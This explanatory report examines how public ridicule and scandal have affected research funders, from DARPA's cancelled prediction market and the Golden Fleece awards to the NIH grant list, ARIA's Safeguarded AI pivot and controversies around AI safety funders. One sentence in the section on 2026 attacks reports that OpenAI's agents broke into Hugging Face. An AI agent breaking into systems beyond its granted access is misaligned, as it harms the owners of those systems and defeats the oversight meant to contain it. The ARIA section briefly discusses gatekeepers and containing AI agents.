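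Dalrymple also hoped to change how companies release AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls the original aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its work in this way. To lay the foundations, the agency funded very abstract mathematics. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", by an independent researcher, and a project by Vanessa Kosoy on a mathematical theory of learning and AI safety. The programme uses category theory, which studies how structures relate and combine, to join different kinds of models together. The research was novel and might well have failed, but it was unlikely to cause a scandal.

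The programme changed course abruptly in late 2025, when it was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon gain many of the same abilities. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop the competition immediately. The chief executive agreed during a call, and they cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The agency moved £18 million to the mathematical tools.

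In 2026, ARIA cancelled a planned competition for uses in physical systems such as power grids. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity, where AI can help attackers as well as defenders.

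The new plan builds on an earlier DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. Researchers in that programme used mathematical proofs to secure software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the software held up against sustained attacks by testers. The method was too slow to use widely because people had to do so much of the proving. Ammann expects AI agents to make it far faster.

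By December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It was still accepting applications but expected to fund only a few, and might make no awards in some rounds. The programme will end in late 2027. As of December, its published team list included Dalrymple as an adviser but no programme director.

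It is too early to tell whether the bet has succeeded, but it shows how personal discretion works in practice. After a few conversations, Dalrymple cancelled a competition that had lost its purpose, whereas a panel might have felt obliged to pick a winner. Applicants were among those who lost out, because they had spent time on proposals that nobody would fund. Since the cancelled research never took place, nobody can check whether he was right to cancel it.

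The changes also moved the programme further from alignment. Secure software could limit the damage from a misaligned AI system, but it doesn't make the system pursue the right aims. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI agents help the programme will depend on how aligned and reliable they are, so the programme now relies partly on other people's alignment research. Cybersecurity is also easier to defend in public than a plan to put gatekeepers around all powerful AI. The agency, however, attributes the change to AI progress and the lack of international agreement, and nothing in its account suggests that it was avoiding embarrassment.

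In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to object that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, planned to keep his post while taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would protect confidence in the agency's independence. Her questions about ARIA concerned Clifford's two jobs, and she didn't criticise the research it had funded.

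## What public ridicule has cost research funders

DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, a cancelled market for bets on Middle East events, is a useful example of the harm ridicule can do, because one of its designers kept a detailed record. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, traders think the event has about a 30% chance. Such markets had already beaten established forecasters on things like elections and film sales, and in 2001 DARPA invited firms to test them on questions that mattered to the military. The economist Robin Hanson helped a small company called Net Exchange design the Policy Analysis Market as one of these tests. He tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

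### What people would have bet on

The designers chose eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Each quarter, traders would predict each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with American military and financial involvement there. They would also predict a few broader figures, such as world trade and the number of American military casualties.

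Traders could also bet on combinations of events. In an example Looney reproduces from the project's website, a contract on the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy costs 35 cents, one on the Iraqi regime surviving a month of war costs 50 cents, and one that pays only if both happen costs 30 cents. Traders therefore put the monarchy's chance of falling at 60% (30 ÷ 50) if the Iraqi regime survives and 10% ((35 − 30) ÷ 50) if it doesn't. An analyst could see from these prices that traders thought the monarchy was more likely to fall in a longer war.

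The idea didn't work at first. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days. The team then tested software that always offers to buy or sell, so that traders don't have to wait for each other. With it, six people set 255 separate prices in five minutes. The software loses money on average to well-informed traders, and the team had budgeted only $50,000 for those losses, so it planned to limit each bet to a few tens of dollars. Looney gives the limit as $100, but nobody could have won a large sum under either limit.

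The project was cheap. Net Exchange had contracts for up to about $950,000 over roughly three years, and Looney put the cost of launching the market at perhaps less than $1 million. Michael Foster, the official who had persuaded DARPA to fund the research, had asked for another $8 million over the next few years but hadn't received it. Trading was due to start in September 2003 with 100 testers, who would get $100 each.

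### Cancelled in a day

On 28 July 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, publicly attacked the project. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to the DefenseTech post *A Case for Terror Futures?*. Schoen (2003) reported in *Pentagon kills 'terror futures market'* that Dorgan called it "unbelievably stupid". The next day Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, said it would give people an incentive to commit terrorism. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, then announced that he and the programme's director had agreed to stop it.

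Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. But the project's publicity had made that mistake easy to make. Net Exchange's president had put the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack on a sample screen on the website, as colourful examples. When DARPA described the wider research programme, FutureMAP, to Congress, its example was how the programme might predict a biological attack on Israel.

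DARPA's press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave technical reasons for canceling the program. The director asked whether enemies could manipulate the prices, and whether people would keep trading if the government used the market to prevent attacks. These were reasonable questions, but the agency had long known about them, and Hanson's team had been running experiments on price manipulation from the beginning. The director admitted that he had reconsidered the questions "in light of the recent concerns". Only the evening before, the agency had told reporters that such markets were often better than expert opinion.

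Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether DARPA could drop the offensive parts. The agency seems to have made little effort to explain. It issued a short statement on the first day and declined Schoen's request for an interview.

John Poindexter, the retired admiral who ran the office responsible for the programme, soon resigned. He was already notorious for his part in the Iran–Contra affair, which probably weakened his position. Foster kept his main job at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Net Exchange had spent about two thirds of its main contract, so it probably lost around $250,000. Half a dozen teams that had just won $100,000 each for related research lost most of that too, although several of them had no part in the Policy Analysis Market.

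### Were better-informed journalists kinder?

Hanson later tested whether the people who knew most about the market liked it more. Independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable (Econlib, 2005), and Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed. Articles tended to be more favourable if they mentioned somebody with first-hand knowledge, appeared later, were longer, reported news instead of giving an opinion, or ran in publications that were more prestigious or came out less often.

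All six signs pointed the same way. According to Hanson's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *terrorism futures*, his model predicts that a 2,000-word news article that mentions an insider and appears in a prestigious monthly 100 days after the row will give a solidly favourable impression. He concluded that the government had followed uninformed opinion.

Hanson had an interest in this result because he had helped design the market, though using independent raters was a sensible precaution. A bigger problem is that none of the six signs measures knowledge directly. A reporter who talks to an insider will hear the insider's defence, whether or not it is a good one. Critics also had little reason to keep writing after the project was cancelled, while supporters could still complain about the decision. One reader on Econlib suggested that it takes time to think up a justification for a bad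 idea. These explanations account less well for the results on publication prestige and article length, so the study gives some support to the view that informed people were more favourable.

Even if Hanson is right, a funder can't take much comfort from it, because good coverage 100 days later does little to help a project that lasted one day.

The market might have failed anyway. Another reader on Econlib pointed out that its website was five simple pages and showed no arrangements for settling trades, handling tax or resolving disputes. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and was only a month from starting with its first users. Looney thought the market could have supplied cheap and useful intelligence about general political and economic conditions. He doubted it would do as well on terrorist attacks, because traders would have little information and might follow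 their emotions, and he thought DARPA had oversold the idea.

### What became of forecasting

The ridicule didn't stop people betting on political events. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003), published less than two weeks after the cancellation, pointed out that the University of Iowa had run election markets since 1988. An Irish site, Tradesports, had taken bets on when Saddam Hussein would fall. Before the Iraq war, about $1.5 million changed hands there in bets on whether it would happen, more than DARPA's market would have cost to launch.

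Academic work also continued. A collection edited by Hahn and Tetlock includes studies of how market prices moved during the 2004 presidential election. The Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* notes that commercial markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket have grown rapidly in the past few years.

The US government was funding much the same research again about eight years after DARPA's market was cancelled. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which teams competed to forecast events abroad. It also paid for a market at Hanson's university where people could forecast combinations of events. A tournament that scores forecasts doesn't need to pay anyone for predicting a death, which may have made it easier to defend.

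Eight years is still a long delay for an intelligence agency, and nobody knows what the market would have found in the meantime. The later success of commercial markets doesn't show what it would have found, because far fewer people know anything about political stability in Syria than the millions who want to bet on an American election.

### When critics object to what a project would do

Poindexter's office was in trouble before anyone ridiculed the forecasting market. Its best-known project was Total Information Awareness, later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness. Looney describes it as a plan for computer systems that could scan commercial databases on millions of Americans for patterns of terrorist activity. Critics objected that this would invade privacy. By the summer of 2003, the Senate had voted to cancel the whole office's funding because of the project. That would also have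 ended FutureMAP, but the House of Representatives had not agreed.

These critics objected to the purpose of Total Information Awareness, which was to search private records. Learning exactly how it worked could easily have made someone more worried, so better publicity couldn't have answered their main complaint. Publicity might have helped the forecasting market, since people who understood exactly how it worked might have stopped worrying about bets on individual attacks.

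The forecasting market also faced some serious objections. Salon journalist Scott Rosenberg thought terrorists might place decoy bets to mislead intelligence agencies. Wyden told Schoen that trading on terrorism was "morally over the line". If contracts on assassinations were possible, that objection didn't rest on a misunderstanding of how the market worked.

| Complaint | Project | What could have answered it? |
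|---|---|---|
| People will bet on individual attacks | Forecasting market | An accurate description |
| Terrorists will get rich from their own attacks | Forecasting market | Pointing out the limit on bets |
| Enemies will place misleading bets | Forecasting market | Experiments, which had begun |
| It is wrong to profit from predicting a death | Forecasting market | A rule against such contracts |
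| The government will search through private records | Total Information Awareness | Strict limits on the data, or abandoning the project |

On the second complaint, Looney adds that a terrorist who wanted to profit from an attack could already make far more by betting on oil or airline shares. Net Exchange's president thought a terrorist's bets would be useful because a sudden price jump would act as a warning.

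The two projects shared an office and an unpopular director, so it's hard to say how much damage the ridicule did by itself. The Senate might have ended the forecasting research within months even if Wyden and Dorgan had never noticed it. Within two months of the row, Congress and the Pentagon had ended all of the office's research. The privacy complaints probably explain most of that, because the office had already nearly lost its funding over them.

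Total Information Awareness is a reminder that a funder shouldn't treat all public criticism as ignorance. An alignment funder can explain the work when a grantee is mocked for an odd title, but if people are angry because they understand the work and think it's dangerous, the funder needs to consider whether they are right.

### The Golden Fleece

From March 1975 until 1988, Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin, gave a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for what he considered the worst waste of public money. Most awards went to things like financial mismanagement, and only a minority to science. But studies of romantic love, the smiles of bowlers and the sexual habits of Japanese quail produced the most sensational headlines, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter*.

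The first award went to the NSF for funding research on love by the psychologists Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Hatfield. They received a flood of critical and even threatening letters and phone calls, and both believe the stigma later cost them federal grants. Berscheid also blames the award and its consequences for ending her marriage and her hopes of retiring early. Nobody can check how reviewers would have treated their later applications without the award, but it did bring them threats and distress.

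Other psychologists suffered less. In 1976 Proxmire mocked Robert Baron's research on heat and aggression as a study of how "scantily clad women" affected Chicago's male drivers. Baron's dean advised him to ignore it. Instead, Baron explained his research to reporters and told them that the study Proxmire singled out had cost taxpayers nothing. The reporters turned against Proxmire, who backed off. Michael Domjan, who won the award in 1988 for his research on quail, found the episode very disturbing but thought it had little effect on his career.

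Alan Kraut, who led the association, recalled that agencies first responded to the awards by delaying and giving out as little information as possible. This annoyed Congress and reporters and made things worse. Later the agencies began explaining behavioural research to journalists before anyone attacked it, and by the early 1980s the awards had lost much of their force. DARPA said little in 2003 and cancelled its project within a day, so it never found out whether Baron's approach would have worked.

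Proxmire's awards were well known enough to prompt a response. AAU's *The Golden Goose Award* explains that Congressman Jim Cooper proposed a Golden Goose Award for odd-sounding federal research that turned out to be valuable. The award is good publicity for science, but it has the same survivorship bias as lists of bold grants that succeeded.

### The man who studied clenched jaws

The second award, in April 1975, was for Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression. The NSF, NASA and the Office of Naval Research had spent almost half a million dollars on it over seven years. Hutchinson wanted an objective measure of aggression and recorded, among other things, how animals clenched their jaws under stress. According to FindLaw's text of the later Supreme Court judgment, NASA and the Navy hoped the work would help people who had to live in cramped quarters in space or under the sea.

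Proxmire told the Senate that Hutchinson had "made a fortune from his monkeys" and that the government should get out of "this 'monkey business'". His assistant had phoned Hutchinson beforehand, and Hutchinson had protested that the summary of his work was inaccurate and incomplete. Proxmire's office sent it to 275 journalists and news organisations anyway.

According to Irion's *What Proxmire's Golden Fleece Did For--And To--Science*, Hutchinson's funders withdrew one by one over the next two years. The research department at the state hospital where he worked closed in June 1975, two months after the award. The judgment doesn't include a reason for the closure, which the hospital could have planned long before. Hutchinson moved to a non-profit foundation and took his remaining grants with him.

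Hutchinson asked for a retraction and an apology, and sued for $8 million when Proxmire didn't reply. Two courts found for Proxmire. In 1979 the Supreme Court reversed them, ruling that receiving public grants did not make Hutchinson a public figure, so he wouldn't have to meet the very high standard of proof that applies to public figures. It also held that the constitutional protection for speeches in Congress doesn't cover newsletters and press releases.

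Proxmire settled in March 1980. He agreed to pay $10,000 and about $5,000 in court costs, according to The Michigan Daily's *Golden Fleece award bites back* (1980). The Association for Psychological Science later wrote that Hutchinson never collected the money, perhaps meaning the $8 million. The $10,000 would have paid for about seven weeks of Hutchinson's research at the rate the agencies had been funding it.

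The case also cost Proxmire nearly $125,000 in defence costs, according to a biography excerpted by WisPolitics. Taxpayers paid at first, as his opponents pointed out, and he gradually repaid the money, beginning with royalties from a book about the awards. He kept giving the awards for another eight years, though their historian, Leigh Shaffer, thought the ruling had made him less reckless.

### What happened to the National Science Foundation

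The NSF might have expected to suffer most, because the first two awards went to projects it had funded. In *Golden Fleece 2.0?*, Baldwin (2014) describes a hard year for the foundation. Congressman Robert Bauman proposed that Congress approve every NSF grant, which would have let politicians block anything that sounded silly. In July 1975 Congress held six days of hearings on how the NSF chose its grants.

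Bauman's proposal never took effect. Nearly everyone at the hearings supported peer review, and John Conlan, one of the foundation's main critics, wanted the staff to rely on it more. Proxmire was the exception, arguing that peer review kept money going to established people, ideas and institutions. Many researchers who study science funding would now take that complaint seriously.

The NSF responded by setting up an office to check that its staff gave proper weight to both positive and negative reviews. It also started sending applicants the full text of their reviews, which it still does. These changes made the foundation more accountable, but probably also made it harder for staff to back a proposal the reviewers disliked.

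Proxmire was not solely responsible for them. Bauman and Conlan were mainly angry about an NSF-funded social science course for schools, and the economy was weak. The foundation's relations with Proxmire also recovered. Richard Atkinson, its director in the late 1970s, recalled that the senator had become a "good friend" to it by the end of the decade.

Politicians continued to ridicule research grants. In 2014 Lamar Smith, the Republican chair of the House science committee, obtained the confidential reviews of 50 NSF grants and publicly mocked some of them. A funder can recover from one campaign and face another from the opposite party a generation later.

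### Scientists on a list

In July 2003, the same month as the row over DARPA's market, Congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. In October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify those five grants and five others. A committee employee then sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for research on sex, drug use and other behaviour connected with HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later claimed to have written the list.

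Zerhouni had every listed grant reviewed, found them all scientifically sound and defended them to Congress, and nobody lost a grant. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied what the researchers did next. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then surveyed all 162 people whose grants critics had named in Congress or on the list, and 82 replied.

| What the researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
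|---|---|
| Removed words that might attract attention from grant applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or decided not to renew one | 17% |
| Changed a study to make it less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy | 5% (four people) |
| Had already applied to the NIH again | 90% |

Many of the changes were cosmetic. Researchers assumed that the list's authors had searched a public database for words like "gay" and "sex workers", so they removed such words. One told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended these changes. Sometimes their advice went beyond wording, and one researcher felt that following it honestly would have meant doing a different project.

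Other changes affected what people learned. One researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead. Another did not revise a proposal about men who have sex with men, although reviewers had already commented on it. Researchers avoided subjects such as abortion, condom use and childhood sexual abuse.

Most carried on in some form, as the last row shows. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work, but even they censored their applications. Of the four who changed their careers, two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

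Kempner was cautious about what her survey proves. She had no comparison group, and people were recalling decisions from two or three years before. Those who replied may not have been typical. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena her data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study. If none of the 80 people who didn't reply had dropped any work, the 14 respondents who had would be about 9% of everyone named, rather than 17% of those who replied. If frightened people were less likely to reply, the true share could also be higher. The survey couldn't count students or younger researchers who saw the list and chose another subject.

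Some researchers gave up work even though the NIH did most of what they could want from a funder under attack, and not necessarily because they expected the agency to punish them. Of those surveyed, 71% agreed the controversy had created a "chilling effect", but only about a third thought it had hurt their own chances of getting NIH money. Kempner suggests many were confident about their own chances because they had already made their applications safer.

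The NIH's refusal to give in didn't end the attacks either. The House later passed similar amendments from another congressman, though none had become law by 2006. We can't tell whether DARPA's complete retreat or the NIH's refusal attracted more trouble later, because we have only two agencies to compare and their critics were so different.

### How far the damage spread

Ridicule did the most certain harm to individual projects and people. It did less to the agencies.

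| Case | The work under attack | Other researchers | The funder | The subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's forecasting market | Ended in a day | Other teams lost contracts | Lost a small programme, then a whole office, mostly over privacy | Continued elsewhere, with government money again by 2011 |
| Hutchinson's research | Lost its funding over about two years | Some feared the same treatment | Hearings and new procedures at the NSF | Psychologists still studied aggression |
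| NIH grants | All continued | Some people dropped later studies | Spent time reviewing more than 250 grants | Lost some studies, but nobody knows how many |

The direct losses were small by the agencies' standards. DARPA gave up perhaps $1 million in unspent contracts, plus whatever part of Foster's $8 million it might have granted. None of these episodes is known to have reduced an agency's total budget by much. DARPA's reputation survived well enough for Congress to create ARPA-E on the same model in 2007.

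For researchers, the effects could last much longer. Hutchinson spent five years in a legal dispute and received little money from it. Berscheid and Hatfield were still describing the consequences three decades later. A funder estimating the reputational risk of a strange grant should include the risk to the grantee, who may have no other income and no press office.

These cases probably exaggerate how often ridicule does serious damage, because people remember the ones that went badly. Proxmire gave a monthly award for almost 14 years, and later accounts describe lasting harm to only a few recipients. Most odd-sounding grants never attracted a politician's attention. A proper estimate would need a list of every grant that public figures mocked and a comparison group of similar grants that they did not mock.

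Politicians have less power over a private funder than over these agencies, but alignment researchers who see a colleague mocked could still quietly choose safer subjects and duller titles, as researchers did after the NIH list. This could happen even if the funder never gives in to pressure and nobody cancels a grant. The funder would see only the applications they sent, so to measure the loss it would have to ask them what they had left out.

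## What has damaged the reputations of AI safety funders

During the 2024 argument over Good Ventures' withdrawals, a commenter claimed that most of the recent bad press concerned areas the foundation would keep funding. The best-known scandals involving AI safety funders are one test of that claim.

### A fan novel for mathematics prizewinners

In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to the winners of two mathematics olympiads. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the novel, in which Harry reasons like a scientist. Online critics thought it absurd that a fund for humanity's long-term future would pay for roughly 650 copies of fan fiction.

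The Long-Term Future Fund never paid for the books. Its managers could only recommend grants, and *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) opened with a warning that the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, still had to check them all. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), a private donor paid for the books before the Centre had decided, so nobody knows whether the Centre would have refused. It did refuse another recommendation from that round, $20,000 for work to prevent burnout, because the first version didn't meet legal requirements and the Centre thought the revised one fell outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded that work too.

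The books accounted for about 3% of the money the managers recommended. The same list included $30,000 for a researcher who wanted to connect "the internal and external views of value synthesis". Few outsiders could explain that project or say what is wrong with it, but almost everyone has heard of Harry Potter. The books were also meant to interest talented students in the field, rather than being research themselves. There is no clear sign that the fund lost a donor over the episode, and it continued making grants for another seven years.

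Oliver Habryka, one of the managers at the time, wrote that some of his recommendations had other arguments that were easier to defend publicly, but that he had tried to give his actual reasons. This honesty was useful to donors, but it also gave critics more to quote.

### What FTX's grantees had to give back

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had promised huge sums for work on global catastrophic risks, including AI, before it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. A bankruptcy estate can try to recover some of the gifts a company made before it failed, so charities that had done nothing wrong faced demands to return money they had often already spent.

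The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many of the movement's projects. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, they paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *FTX examiner report*, a forum post about the bankruptcy, says the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The post's author knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands.

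Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it before the collapse. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused. Most other grantees no longer faced new claims after the deadline passed in November 2024, unless they had agreed to extend it (*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*).

These repayments were legal costs, and grantees would have faced them even if no newspaper had written about FTX. The damage to trust is harder to measure. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that effective altruism grew steadily until 2022 and that FTX's collapse damaged it badly. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks the movement is growing again. Britain's charity regulator investigated the British half of Effective Ventures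 and found that its governance had weaknesses but that the trustees had tried to correct them promptly.

FTX is also still a source of new scandals. In September 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced that the funding platform had hired Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister company, Alameda Research. She had already worked there for two months under the name "Carol". Austin Chen, who hired her, wrote that he believed in redemption, that she had served her prison sentence and that she had already found several errors in Manifund's financial records. He apologised for the pseudonym but still endorsed using it.

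One commenter predicted that "all sorts of EA orgs" would "take collateral damage". Ten weeks later, the socialist magazine Jacobin ran an article mostly about how Coefficient Giving and others spend their money. The photograph at the top was of Ellison, whom Coefficient hadn't hired.

### A letter to a Swedish foundation

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, damaged its reputation by offering a grant to a foundation tied to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish newspaper. In 2022 it considered the foundation's media project and sent a letter saying that it had approved $100,000 and intended to pay promptly once the foundation had registered, but it never paid the grant.

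The institute said that its checks then showed the foundation did not share its values, and that it rejected the proposal in November 2022. A Swedish website asked about the matter in mid-December, and the story became public in January 2023. The institute replied that it had paid nothing, would never fund the group and had decided this before any journalist contacted it. Its president, Max Tegmark, said it was improving its vetting.

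The timing supports the institute's claim that it didn't back out because of the press. It doesn't explain why, before finding out who the applicants were, the institute wrote a letter saying it had approved a grant. Some effective altruists also thought its later description of the letter was too mild. No lasting loss of donors or allies has come to light. Because a media project is a conventional thing to fund, searching the newspaper's website would have been a better safeguard than a rule against unconventional ideas.

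### The "effective altruist castle"

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house, in April 2022. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million at the time) for its purchase, renovation and running. Effective Ventures planned to use it as a conference venue, following the example of those the Rockefeller Foundation and others had paid for, but critics saw the purchase as people who talked about saving the most lives per dollar buying themselves a stately home.

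Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell the house. It closed to events in 2024, and Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million. The £17.3 million in grants also covered renovation and running costs, so the difference between the two figures overstates the loss on the building, but Effective Ventures confirmed that it sold the building for less than it had paid.

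People close to the decision to sell Wytham Abbey disagree about how much publicity influenced it. In the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, Habryka called the sale the result of a "PR-management strategy" and argued that leaving the house empty or selling it cheaply made no economic sense. The Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated the project replied that the running costs clearly exceeded what the events were worth. The employee said the project would have comfortably passed before FTX collapsed, but the funder had since raised its standard because less money was available. The employee ranked publicity among the top 10 considerations but not the top three.

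The evaluator's account deserves more weight than Habryka's because the evaluator did the analysis, while Habryka was inferring motives from conversations. But the evaluator also wrote that if the result had been more favourable, they would have looked more closely at publicity, which would probably have been a moderately strong reason against further funding. Publicity doesn't seem to be why Wytham Abbey closed, though it might have been if the events had been better value.

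The evaluation contains some direct evidence of reputational harm. Some organisations didn't want to hold events at the house because they feared being associated with it, though some of them were more concerned about being associated with effective altruism as a whole. Another commenter suspected that people whose funding had been cut resented having to defend "the castle".

Alexander Berger was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, and he later regretted not objecting. He had thought that it wasn't his place to stop it because it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, but he had overlooked the harm to many people and organisations that had nothing to do with the building. Afterwards he wanted a higher bar for spending that could look "profligate or irresponsible", but he still wanted to make big bets that could fail in embarrassing ways.

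### From a "doomer" conspiracy to shrimp

Unlike earlier attacks, those of 2025 and 2026 targeted the whole field. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called the remarks an attempt to intimidate critics.

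The next month Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations concerned with AI catastrophe and their donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that she traced more than $1 billion to a few philanthropists, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Her map later covered nearly $3 billion. Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and wanted both AI's benefits and protection from its risks.

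Sacks's evidence that this money had changed public opinion was weak. He pointed out that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, but many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the dangers these donors emphasise.

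In a 2026 report, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged by a network centred on Coefficient Giving, according to the New York Post, quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. AI alone seems unlikely to account for so much, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts everything Coefficient has ever given at $7 billion, including grants for global health and animal welfare.

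In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Justin Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had planned the campaign. He found real links between the letter's organisers and the movement's funders, but some were weak. For example, he noted that one organiser had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but the organiser joined in 2024, after FTX had collapsed. Shared funders and friends make coordination easier, but the break-in also gave the employees an obvious reason to sign.

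By September senior officials had joined the criticism of effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that began "Americanism, not effective altruism" and an under-secretary who called the ideology "dangerous". In a memo, the White House accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", though Good Ventures had stopped funding shrimp welfare two years earlier.

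Robinson treated the scrutiny as a chance to open up and explain more. He told the news agency AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret.

The attacks haven't visibly reduced funding. Semafor reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public about AI either, since a poll cited by Nolan and Forlini found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity. Some allies now distance themselves from the movement, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had links to the movement in its early days. The effect on policy is harder to judge, because the administration opposed AI regulation anyway.

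### Money, friends and missing experts

Several critics make points that don't depend on the field's odd ideas. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the money mostly circulates among people who already belong to the movement. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient gave in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term risks and about $150 million to global health and development. Robinson told AFP that global health had received much more than AI for many years. He may have been counting every donor in the movement, but by 2025 Coefficient, its largest funder, was giving more to long-term risks than to global health.

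Jacobin is less convincing when it cites Anthropic's valuation as proof that AI safety isn't a neglected field. Investors are paying for products, not for research that nobody can sell. Jacobin also complains that some safety research has mainly made AI more capable, a worry that many effective altruists share.

Funders' own records give some support to the complaint about insiders. In the olympiad books round, one manager recommended $30,000 for a man he had founded a company with. He disclosed the connection and may have known better than anyone how good the man was, but to an outsider it still looks like a friend paying a friend. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that the new AI fortunes will pass through a small group of advisers such as Coefficient and Longview.

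In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies and its openness to handing the future to AI. This is nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint, so a funder can't satisfy both. If it tried to avoid all criticism, it would have nothing left to fund.

Venkatesh Rao says in *EA Safety* (2026) that he knows and likes many of the people he criticises. He thinks they are good at attaching probabilities to claims but bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers, including its assumptions about what counts as valuable and who gets to set priorities. He wants other institutions to check their power as it grows, though he doesn't think their aims are malign.

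*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) targets strangeness itself. Faine Greenwood jokes about a country that ignores drones crashing into airliners and pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Greenwood's serious complaint is that experienced safety experts are out of work while the money and attention go to a small social circle that mixes with the company employees it is supposed to check.

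Better publicity could counter the jokes, at least for some readers, but not the complaint about who receives the money. Funders could address that complaint only by paying more people from outside their circle, such as engineers who have made aircraft safer, and letting some of them choose grants.

### Sorting the scandals by cause

| Case | Sum | Main cause | Would a rule against strange research have prevented it? |
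|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad books | $28,000 recommended, none of it paid by the fund | Idea | No, because the books weren't research |
| FTX | $26.8M repaid by Effective Ventures alone | Fraud | No |
| Ellison's job at Manifund | A salary | Person | No |
| Swedish foundation | $100,000 promised, nothing paid | Association | No |
| Wytham Abbey | £17.3M | Spending | No |
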